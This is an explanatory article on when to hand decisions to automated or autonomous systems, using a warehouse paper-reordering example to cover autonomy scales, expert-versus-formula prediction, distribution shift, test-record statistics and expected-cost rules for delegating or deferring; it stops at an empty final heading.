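# Automation and autonomy in AI decision support: when to delegate decisions in changing, hard-to-predict environments

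## What automation, autonomy and decision authority mean

Automation means that a machine follows a procedure whose conditions and steps people set in advance. Autonomy means that a machine chooses its own course of action towards a goal, including in situations its designers did not list. Organisations use both. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) that by 2015 US card companies were checking more than 1,200 payments a second and spotting fraud within 10 milliseconds. More recently, companies have begun to use AI agents, which are programs that plan a series of steps and carry them out with software tools. These programs are usually built on a language model. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) notes that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate with many of its suppliers.

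A decision support system only informs or advises a person, who then makes the decision. Decision authority is permission to make a decision and have it carried out without anyone else's approval. Delegation means giving a machine that authority over a defined set of decisions. The authority comes from the organisation, not the software, so the same program can advise in one company and decide in another. A manager can often switch it between those roles by changing a setting.

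The Defense Science Board considers a system automated, however well it runs, if it follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system must compose and select among different courses of action, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. This distinction differs from the common view, in which autonomy is often treated as a high degree of automation.

A warehouse shows the difference. Suppose it sells 40 cartons of printer paper a day, waits 5 days for a delivery and keeps a reserve of 60 cartons against bad luck. The textbook rule is to reorder when stock falls to

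40 × 5 + 60 = 260 cartons.

A program that checks the count every night and sends a standard order at 260 is automation, because people made all the choices beforehand. Another program might be given the goal of keeping paper in stock as cheaply as possible, plus access to prices and sales forecasts. It may split the order between two suppliers, buy early ahead of a strike, or move cartons from another site, even though nobody listed those moves. This planner is autonomous in the sense above even if a buyer has to approve every order it draws up. Ranking the two programs by how much of the work the machine does would wrongly make the nightly one more autonomous, because it runs without people.

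The rule and the planner also fail differently. If the supplier's delivery time rises from 5 days to 12, the rule still reorders at 260 cartons, which is six and a half days of sales, so the shelf is empty for the other five and a half. Once somebody notices the problem, they can fix it in a minute by raising the trigger to 540. The planner might detect the late deliveries and order sooner, but it might also treat one late delivery as a trend and order far too much paper, and nobody could fix that by correcting a single number.

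The distinction between automation and autonomy is not always clear. Many systems feed a learned forecast into a fixed formula. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, and preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of machine involvement came from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles and manipulator arms that people operate from a distance. A fully independent machine was beyond the technology of the day, so they looked at which parts of the work a computer could usefully take over. Sheridan later explained in the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

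The scale has ten levels of automation. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints them in the condensed form that most later writers use. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and the person takes every decision and action. At levels 2 to 4 the computer gives advice, from a complete set of options at level 2 to a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts without consulting the person first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only what it selects at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

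The wording of the veto level changed between the 1978 original and the condensed list. In the original, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list gives the person "a restricted time to veto", which changes the supervisor's job. Johnson and colleagues add that the original table, which set out human and computer functions side by side, had no entry for stopping the machine.

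Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. In the warehouse, scanners may count the cartons and software may forecast sales without human help. If a buyer still picks the quantity and telephones the supplier, no decision has been delegated, even though much of the work is automated.

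"Degree of automation" usually refers to both how many stages the machine covers and how independently it works at each. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the degree mainly by its effect on human performance, because automation changes people's work rather than simply removing part of it. Experimenters have since tested this at length. The secondary criteria were reliability and how serious a decision's consequences could be.

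### One order of paper, four settings

Stock has fallen to 260 cartons. In the simplest setting, the system only displays the count and recent sales, and the buyer decides whether to order, how much and from whom. If the buyer is ill that day, no one places an order.

In the next setting, the system recommends ordering 400 cartons from the usual supplier, and the buyer approves or enters another figure. The system now covers the first three stages and, once the buyer approves, the fourth. It still has no authority to decide, and it places no order unless the buyer responds. A buyer who approves everything without reading may have handed over the decision in practice, but the organisation has not given the system that authority.

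Then the company changes one setting, so that the order goes out at four o'clock unless the buyer cancels it. The forecast and the screen stay the same, but if the buyer is ill and doesn't respond, the order is now delivered. By the definition above, the machine has decision authority, subject to a veto, because it needs nobody's approval to proceed. How useful the veto is depends on things outside the software, such as whether the buyer sees the notice in time and knows anything the forecast left out. It also matters what the warehouse sells, because unwanted paper can be stored for a month, while unwanted fresh fish is a loss by the weekend.

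In the last setting the system acts alone, and the buyer learns of the order from a log or when the delivery arrives. The system's authority can still be limited. Trumpler and colleagues list stock replenishment among the decisions that agents carry out within predefined boundaries, while people set the constraints and supervise. For example, a company might cap each order at 600 cartons and allow only approved suppliers.

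Delegating a decision also requires settling where the system's competence ends. A system's operating conditions are the range of situations for which people designed and tested it. Its fallback is what it does when it leaves them, such as stopping or calling the buyer. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a thermostat, which manages a house well without supervision but isn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica.

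The order's reversibility, meaning how fully and easily people can undo its effects, also matters for all four settings. The buyer can cancel for free before the supplier packs the order, and may be able to return the paper for a fee afterwards. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat reversibility as a property of the task, separate from the task's uncertainty and the machine's freedom. On their view, sending an email calls for stricter limits than drafting the same text, because sending can't be undone.

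The nightly rule and the planner could each run in any of the four settings. Choosing the kind of machine is a separate decision from choosing its authority, but companies that buy an "autonomous" product can easily make both decisions at once without noticing.

### Why one scale is not enough

Johnson and colleagues give several reasons not to number the four settings and treat the last as the most advanced. One is that the levels do not form a true order. Fetching options seems like a smaller role than selecting one, but if the machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what was available, the machine may have most of the control over the decision. For example, a reporting screen that leaves out a cheaper supplier influences the purchase without recommending anything.

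A second difficulty is that a machine's autonomy depends on how its task is defined, and almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is narrow enough. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied them to whole missions. Johnson and colleagues point to the cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military contest for driverless vehicles. Some could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. Such a car is semi-autonomous if the task is driving the course, but fully autonomous if the task is following an empty road.

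Bradshaw and colleagues trace much of the confusion to two everyday senses of the word "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than they were allowed to do, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They use "over-trust" for a machine that has more freedom than competence. In the warehouse, requiring a signature on every small order from a planner with an excellent record is under-reliance, and giving a crude rule an unlimited budget is over-trust. A single number cannot show either mismatch, because each is a gap between what a system can do and what it is allowed to do.

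An earlier US Defense Science Board task force, which Bradshaw and colleagues quote at length, reached a similar verdict on practical grounds. It found the levels unproductive as a roadmap for development and urged the Department of Defense to stop debating their definitions. Much of this criticism applies to how others used the list. Sheridan never meant it as guidance for design, and remarked that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. The levels still work well for the narrow job of recording who must do what before one decision takes effect, and the difference between levels 5 and 6 matters as much as it did in 1978.

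In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) disputes a different assumption, that more computer control must mean less human control. He replaces the single line from one to the other with two axes, one for human control and one for automation. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with little human control, since there is no time for anyone to intervene. Piano playing combines high human control with little automation, and a mousetrap is low on both. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both, and his examples include surgical robots, which help surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

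These examples show that the trade-off does not always hold, but not how often designers can avoid it, and Shneiderman places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier. "Control" on his chart also covers very different kinds of involvement. A buyer who sets spending limits once a year has some control over the planner, and so does one who approves 500 orders a day, but the second buyer is probably not exercising much judgement. Critics of the single scale also disagree about what should replace it. Johnson and colleagues want machines that work as members of a team, while Shneiderman rejects that idea and says that computers are not teammates.

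In their work on AI agents, Trumpler and colleagues also distinguish authority from autonomy. Authority determines which decisions an agent is permitted to make, and autonomy is how independently it carries them out in practice. (This use of "autonomy" is looser than the one above and closer to independence.) They tested a measure of that independence in a simulated beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which each firm along a supply chain orders stock from the next. Overall, independence was only weakly linked to costs, but firms further from the customer did better with more of it, while firms nearer the customer did worse. Because this was a simulation, it can't establish how much independence a real firm should give an agent, but it does suggest that the firm's place in the supply chain matters to that decision.

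Field data point to the same gap between what people permit a system to do and how they supervise it in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers. Some of the shift may only reflect people changing the default setting, which requires approval for every action, and code is unusually easy to check. Still, anyone who looked only at the permissions would have wrongly concluded that these users had stopped supervising the agent.

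Authors define "autonomy" in conflicting ways. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as acting without human intervention and uses a separate term, agency, for the capacity to pursue goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it. By that standard, a self-driving car is delegated rather than autonomous as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A buyer therefore learns very little from the word "autonomous" in a brochure, and would do better to find out which orders the product can place and who can stop them.

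In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) recommend that developers write down, before they build a system, what people may delegate to it, with how much authority and oversight, and how control returns to them. This is not hard for the warehouse's orders for paper, so long as sales stay near 40 cartons a day and the lorry takes 5 days. It becomes hard to say which decisions a machine should make alone when sales and delivery times keep changing, and when both a wrong order and waiting for the buyer are expensive.

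## How predictability limits what people and machines can learn

A warehouse's reorder rule for paper works as long as future sales resemble past ones. When they stop, a manager may want to return the decision from the software to an experienced buyer. That helps only if the buyer has learned something about the new conditions that the software doesn't account for. Researchers have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s, mostly in judgments about parolees and patients, and the experts have seldom done better.

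### What makes an environment learnable

Environment validity is how stable and informative the link is between the available cues and later outcomes. The idea is central to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a paper by two psychologists who had expected to disagree (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action and were usually right. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

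They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only when the environment offers valid cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. A burning building, for example, gives signs before it collapses. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers later identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Share traders lack such cues. If public information could predict how a share will do, its price would already reflect that information, so a trader can watch the market for thirty years without learning to predict how shares will do.

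Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasts, like forecasts of share prices, have a validity close to zero. They cite the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who found that highly educated specialists were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Poker has high validity because better play reliably improves the odds, even though good players lose many hands. Likewise, paper sales that swing between 20 and 60 cartons a day may be quite learnable if the swings follow the school calendar.

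Validity can also vary within one job. Auditors may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm, which is a good reason to delegate particular decisions rather than whole jobs. Experts can't rely on their own confidence to tell which tasks they do well. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right only 70% of the time.

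### Why simple formulas often beat experts

The evidence mostly weighs against relying on human judgement where the cues are weak and confusing. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of which Illinois prisoners would break parole. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, and counted how many were favourable for each man. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

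Prison psychiatrists who had the same facts available were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). The psychologist Paul Meehl had made this comparison famous with a 1954 book on clinical versus statistical prediction. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts mentally, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them.

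By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with a formula's, on subjects from medical diagnosis to job performance and bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two methods were roughly equal in another 64, and the experts were more accurate in 8. A clear difference meant a gap of about 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information plus more, and the formula never had information the experts lacked. Grove and Meehl had hoped to identify areas where experts did better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. The experts' training and experience also made little difference.

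Formulas typically have a modest advantage over clinical judgement. In the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found an average advantage of about 10%, with the formula clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis. When the two perform equally well, the formula is usually preferable because it costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The studies all concern human health and behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about supply chains or markets.

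Much of a formula's advantage over human judgement comes from consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's own judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It gave the same answer to the same facts every time, although it contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked.

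A small calculation shows how much wavering can cost. Suppose a formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes. A clinician weighs the facts in the same way, but with random variation from day to day, so that the clinician's judgements have a correlation of 0.8 with the formula's. The clinician's correlation with the outcomes is then

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The predictions explain 16% of the variation in outcomes, down from 25%. Statistical analysis is also better than people at finding weak cues, though people generally find strong, simple cues on their own if they have enough experience and prompt feedback.

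Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do much better than people in two situations. The first is low validity, where cues are weak and must be used consistently. The second is very high validity, where people know what to do but their attention occasionally lapses, as with automatic trains at airports. Between these extremes, a practised expert has the best chance of matching an algorithm. At zero validity, there are no useful cues for a formula or a person to use. Even in the low-validity studies, the formulas were often wrong, though less often than the experts.

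People tend to reject algorithms when outcomes are hard to predict. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. Each additional unit of forecast error mattered less to participants than the one before. If a miss by 50 feels little worse than a miss by 40, a person who is sometimes exactly right can seem preferable to a formula with smaller errors on average. The researchers found that this leads people to favour riskier methods, such as human judgement, in uncertain fields, even though those methods often perform worse.

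### The broken leg

Recht argues that formulas win this contest almost by definition. Both sides have agreed to measure a method by its average score over N people,

(1/N) × Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ),

where pᵢ is the prediction for person i, yᵢ is what happened, and S is the score for that combination. A method that uses only the recorded facts must treat everyone with the same record alike. The best it can do is find, for each such group, the prediction with the highest average score, and that depends only on how often each outcome occurs in the group.

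Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will keep their parole. A rule that predicts success for everyone is right 70 times. Now suppose a psychiatrist correctly senses that 30 will fail but can't tell which. If the psychiatrist picks 30 at random, about 58 of the 100 predictions will be right (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). To beat the rule, the psychiatrist needs information that isn't in the record.

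In Meehl's best-known example of such information, a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of his going near zero, while the table still gives 90%. Meehl accepted that people can notice facts like this, but he wanted someone to record how often their exceptions were right, because people who look for such facts will also find some that don't matter.

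For example, suppose a colleague overrides the table on 60 Fridays. On 10 of them the professor has a broken leg or something equally decisive, and the colleague is right every time. On the other 50 the reason is only a cold or a bad mood, and the professor still goes to the cinema on 45 of them. The colleague is therefore right on 15 of the 60 Fridays, while the table would have been right on 45. Overriding a formula is justified only when a new fact makes the formula's answer probably wrong.

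The facts a formula lacks also depend on the technology. Meehl noted in 1986 that computers could barely recognise printed characters. Recht points out that language models now process detailed health records. A system with access to the professor's email might learn of his broken leg before his colleagues do. People keep the advantage when a decisive fact reaches only them, for example when a lorry driver tells the buyer that the supplier's depot is about to close.

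Algorithms have limits too. Meehl's claim covers only questions with a few possible answers, and he thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. Recht's argument also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Kahneman and Klein make this condition explicit, saying that an algorithm should be used only if changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete. They also require suitable variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and benefits that justify the cost.

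Klein and Kahneman never settled how far simple procedures help once conditions become ambiguous. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that a checklist specifies what to do if a condition holds, but people need expertise to judge whether it does. Kahneman replied that checklists are most needed where validity is low, because they limit overconfidence. The research on formulas supports Kahneman for environments that are noisy but stable. Klein's objection is stronger when the environment has changed, because people can then follow a procedure perfectly even though it no longer fits.

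### Noise, shift, rare events and bad feedback

"Unpredictable" can refer to at least four difficulties with different remedies. Noise is variation that none of the available cues explain. If daily paper sales vary at random around an average of 40 cartons, more data will give a better estimate of the average but won't make it possible to know tomorrow's sales. The buyer and the planner face the same limit, and the best response is to hold a reserve.

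Distribution shift is a change that makes the cases a system handles differ from those it was trained or tested on. Training the system on more data from before the change won't help, and may increase its confidence in wrong answers. Starbucks had this problem with an app that counted syrup, milk and other supplies using cameras and depth sensors on a tablet. The software, made by NomadGo, was 99% accurate in controlled tests, according to The Next Web. But Starbucks kept introducing seasonal cups and limited-time packaging, which could need up to six weeks of retraining, a large part of a holiday season. The developers sometimes learned of a new item only when it was already on the shelf.

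Starbucks retired its AI stock-counting app nine months after deploying it across North America. Maruccia's *Starbucks tried using AI to count syrup bottles* relays a Reuters account in which the app missed a bottle of peppermint syrup while counting others on the same shelf. Distribution shift was one problem, but the stores also had patchy Wi-Fi, and the company's stock system dated from the 1990s. Starbucks said only that it wanted to standardise how its coffeehouses count stock.

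A barista can recognise a cup in a new colour at once, so in this case people coped with the shift much better than the machine. People don't always adapt so well. Larrick and Feiler describe classic experiments in which chess masters glanced at a board from a real game and recalled it far better than novices did. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, the masters' advantage disappeared. Their skill depended on patterns from real play, much as a trained model depends on patterns in its data.

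Rare events are hard to learn from even when nothing has changed. A lender may have thousands of past loans but only a few defaults, which is why Kahneman and Klein treat predicting defaults as a low-validity task. They still regard lending as a success for algorithms, which have made decisions faster, cheaper and less subject to improper influence from race or gender. Loans are numerous and similar enough that even a small share of defaults provides useful examples. A fire at the paper supplier's only depot, however, may never have happened before, so neither the sales history nor the buyer's memory contains an example. Somebody can still work out what such a fire would do, but only by reasoning about it, not by learning from past fires there.

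The last difficulty is feedback that is late, missing, or misleading. Finance professionals often get good feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on their long-term ones, and Kahneman thinks the short-term feedback gives them unjustified confidence in their long-term judgements. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments "wicked" when their feedback leads people to learn the wrong lesson. His example, retold by Kahneman and Klein, is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches came true.

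Missing feedback is more common. When the warehouse runs out of paper, its records show zero sales, not the 40 cartons that customers wanted. A program that learns from those records may forecast lower demand and order even less. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* describes a similar problem for sports selectors. The athletes they choose receive coaching and funding, while those they reject often lose the chance to produce comparable results. Selectors therefore rarely find out whom they were wrong to reject, and their decisions also change the athletes they are trying to judge.

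Better records, such as a log of requests the warehouse couldn't fill, can fix some feedback problems, but they don't reduce noise. Prompt feedback makes shift less dangerous because someone can notice the errors and correct the system before more errors build up.

### What a clean test record can prove

Companies usually test a system before giving it authority, and a long run without failures is reassuring. How reassuring it should be is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the planner places n test orders without a serious mistake, and each order has the same independent probability p of going wrong. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

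(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a serious mistake, the upper bound on the rate of such mistakes is 0.3%. At that rate, a company that places 500 orders a day could face one or two serious mistakes daily. It would need about 30,000 trials without one to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. A single serious mistake in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to nearly 0.5%.

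This calculation treats all orders alike, but failures often cluster in particular conditions. Suppose the planner is faultless on ordinary days and always fails in one dangerous regime, such as simultaneous strikes at two suppliers, which affects 1 order in 2,000. The chance that 1,000 independently drawn trials contain no such order is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61.

About 61% of the time, the test would miss the regime and the planner would pass with a perfect score. At 500 orders a day, the company would then encounter the regime about once every four days. The test would need around 6,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the regime at least once.

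Real tests are often weaker than this because strikes come in clusters, so the trials aren't independent. If the company places its 1,000 test orders over two calm days, it learns little about how the planner performs on other days. The same rate of 1 in 2,000 could also mean that all 500 of a day's orders go wrong together once every five and a half years, and testing more orders on the same calm days wouldn't reveal that.

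The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the test, as the gap between NomadGo's 99% and its results in shops illustrates. Engineers can improve on random trials by simulating strikes, fires and late lorries, but this covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. The same arithmetic applies to people. A buyer with 1,000 good orders has no better statistical guarantee than the planner, though the buyer may be able to draw on experience from outside the job.

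### Complicated and complex decisions

Some management writers distinguish complicated problems, which have many parts but can be analysed, from complex ones, whose parts interact so unpredictably that cause and effect become clear only afterwards. *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment* (2026), from the executive education company Duke CE, puts aircraft engines, fraud detection and protein folding in the first group and geopolitics and financial markets in the second. It advises leaders to ask whether the parameters are known, whether there is a right answer that someone can verify, and whether they can assess causes before acting. If the answer to at least two of these questions is no, it recommends using AI to assist human judgement rather than replace it.

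These are useful questions, and the article adds that most real projects are mixtures. A company entering a new market can let software model taxes and demand while people consider how regulation might develop. But the article doesn't give enough support for its claim that complex decisions must be left to people. Its main example of failed prediction is post-pandemic inflation, which economists and policymakers failed to foresee. It also argues that there is no data on the future, but this is equally true of aircraft engines, and prediction in either case depends on whether past patterns will continue.

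Duke CE concedes that people don't predict better than machines in complex conditions, but later imagines an experienced team that senses a market turning before the data show it. Such a team may exist, and its hunch might reflect a "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the model doesn't account for. However, markets turn rarely and feedback is slow, so the team has had few chances to learn the signs. It would need a record of past calls, including false alarms, before anyone could justify trusting its hunch over the model.

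The remaining argument is that only people can redefine a problem, invent an option without precedent, and take responsibility for a choice whose outcome nobody can know. Responsibility might justify keeping a person in charge even if a machine predicted perfectly, so that part of the argument doesn't depend on complexity. The point about redefining problems is stronger, because a system that compares two suppliers well may never evaluate whether the warehouse should sell paper at all. But researchers need to test whether machines can redefine problems or invent options, and the results have been changing quickly.

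Forecasts of world events are one such test. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports as a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but a year earlier it was 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

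The tie is evidence against assigning forecasts to people simply because the world is complex. But two poor forecasters can tie, and near-term questions are easier than the decade-long ones that Tetlock's experts forecast poorly. People also wrote the questions and set the scoring rules, so the contest did not test whether a bot can decide which questions are worth asking.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how systems cope with unfamiliar situations by putting them in small game-like environments without instructions, where they must work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes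 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup.

These scores make it hard to argue that machines can handle only situations that resemble their training data. But the games are much easier to learn in than a market, because their rules stay fixed, each move has a visible result, and mistakes have no consequences outside the game. They therefore provide the valid cues and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skill. A buyer whose supplier goes bankrupt has neither, and can't replay the event.

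Unpredictability makes the buyer's judgement worse as well as the planner's, so evidence that the planner handles strikes badly isn't enough reason to give those orders back to the buyer. The company needs to compare how both have done on the same kind of order, scored in the same way and including the times the buyer did nothing. If neither has done well, the company may do better to hold more stock or negotiate the right to cancel. If one has done better, the importance of the difference depends on what each mistake costs and how long the order can wait.

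## When handing over a decision has the better expected result

A company that has scored its planner and its buyer on the same kind of order can calculate which of them should decide. It needs four numbers: a, the share of orders the planner gets wrong; h, the share the buyer gets wrong; L, the loss from a wrong order; and k, the cost of involving the buyer, which includes both working time and delay. If the planner decides alone, the expected cost of an order is aL. If the buyer decides, it is hL + k. Delegating is therefore cheaper when

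(a − h)L < k.

Suppose the orders are large and a mistake costs £10,000. The planner gets 1% of orders wrong, the buyer gets 2% wrong, and involving the buyer costs £50. The planner's expected cost is 0.01 × 10,000 = £100 per order. The buyer's is 0.02 × 10,000 + 50 = £250, so delegating to the planner saves £150 per order.

Dividing both sides by L shows that the planner's error rate can exceed the buyer's by up to k/L before the planner becomes the more expensive choice. Here k/L is half a percentage point, so the planner breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%. About 120 correct test orders in a row would show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below that, provided later orders resemble the test ones. If a mistake cost only £500, k/L would be 10 percentage points, and the planner could get almost 12% of orders wrong and still be cheaper. So it can make sense to automate small, frequent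 decisions with mediocre software.

The figure for h has to come from the arrangement that delegation would replace. If the buyer would otherwise see the planner's suggestion before deciding, the company needs to know how often buyers are wrong after seeing it. That rate may differ a lot from how often they are wrong when deciding alone.

### Delegating only the cases the machine is sure of

The company can also delegate some orders and keep others. Let p be the probability that the planner is right about one particular order. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and asking the buyer still costs hL + k, so the planner should act when

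p > 1 − h − k/L = 1 − 0.02 − 0.005 = 97.5%.

The gain from sorting orders this way can be large. Suppose the planner is 99.8% reliable on nine-tenths of orders and 91.8% reliable on the remaining tenth, which still averages 99%. Delegating every order costs an average of £100 per order. Sending the doubtful tenth to the buyer reduces that average to 0.9 × £20 + 0.1 × £250 = £43.

Engineers have studied such rules since the 1950s, when C. K. Chow worked on machines that recognise written characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases and its trade-off, which is that a stricter threshold prevents errors but rejects more cases. In the usual version, an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the machine answers only if its probability of being right is above 1 − c. If c = 0.2, that probability must be above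 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the difference between 88% and 96% then doesn't matter, because the machine answers in both cases. The planner's threshold is Chow's rule with c = h + k/L = 0.025, the cost of asking the buyer as a fraction of the cost of a mistake.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to answer. The case may be ambiguous, meaning the available facts fit more than one answer, or novel, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. Low confidence is a reasonable sign of ambiguity, but a model can be confident and wrong about a novel case. Engineers therefore often add a separate check that compares each case with the training data before the model answers.

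### When stated confidence is wrong

The threshold works only if the planner is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it reports 98% confidence on a group of orders but is right on only 90% of them. Since 98% is above the threshold, it acts without asking the buyer, at an expected cost of 0.10 × £10,000 = £1,000 per order, whereas asking would have cost £250.

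An error this large is easy to find if someone checks. Among 100 orders marked 98%, the company would expect 2 mistakes and see about 10. Telling a true 98% from 97% would take well over a thousand orders, but that error matters much less here, because acting at 97% costs an average of £300, against £250 for asking. If a mistake cost £1 million, the same one-point error would waste about £10,000 per order. The decisions with the most at stake therefore need the most evidence about calibration, but that evidence is hard to collect because they are often the rarest.

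Chow's rule is the best possible when the probabilities are exactly right, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. For probabilities that a model has estimated from data, Hendrickx and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold from the costs and the model's record of correct and false detections, without assuming that the stated probabilities are accurate. For the warehouse, this would mean trying several thresholds on past orders and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. If the planner turned out to be overconfident, the best threshold might be a stated probability of 99.5%.

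### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Sometimes a machine can also do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) examined this choice with LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that worked inside the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

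Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the user wanted and what the system did, and chose the action with the highest expected value. In a simplified form, let w be the cost of opening the calendar when the user doesn't want it, and m the cost of not opening it when the user does. Acting costs (1 − p)w on average and doing nothing costs pm, so acting is better when

p > w/(w + m).

If the system can also ask the user, there are two thresholds instead of one. Asking is a mild nuisance whether or not the user wants the calendar. Suppose an unwanted calendar has a harm of 6, a missing one 4 and a question 1, and let p be the probability that the user wants the calendar. Doing nothing has the lowest expected harm when 4p < 1, so when p is below 25%. Acting has the lowest expected harm when 6(1 − p) < 1, so when p is above about 83%. Between those two points, the system should ask.

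The thresholds also change with the circumstances, so no single level of confidence is right for a given system. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold.

LookOut also did less when its information was incomplete. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. A planner could similarly order 100 cartons when the need for 400 is uncertain, which lowers the cost of an error without improving the forecast. Horvitz measured how long users read a message before they turned to the calendar, but did not report testing whether the thresholds saved them time.

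### Training a model to hand over the right cases

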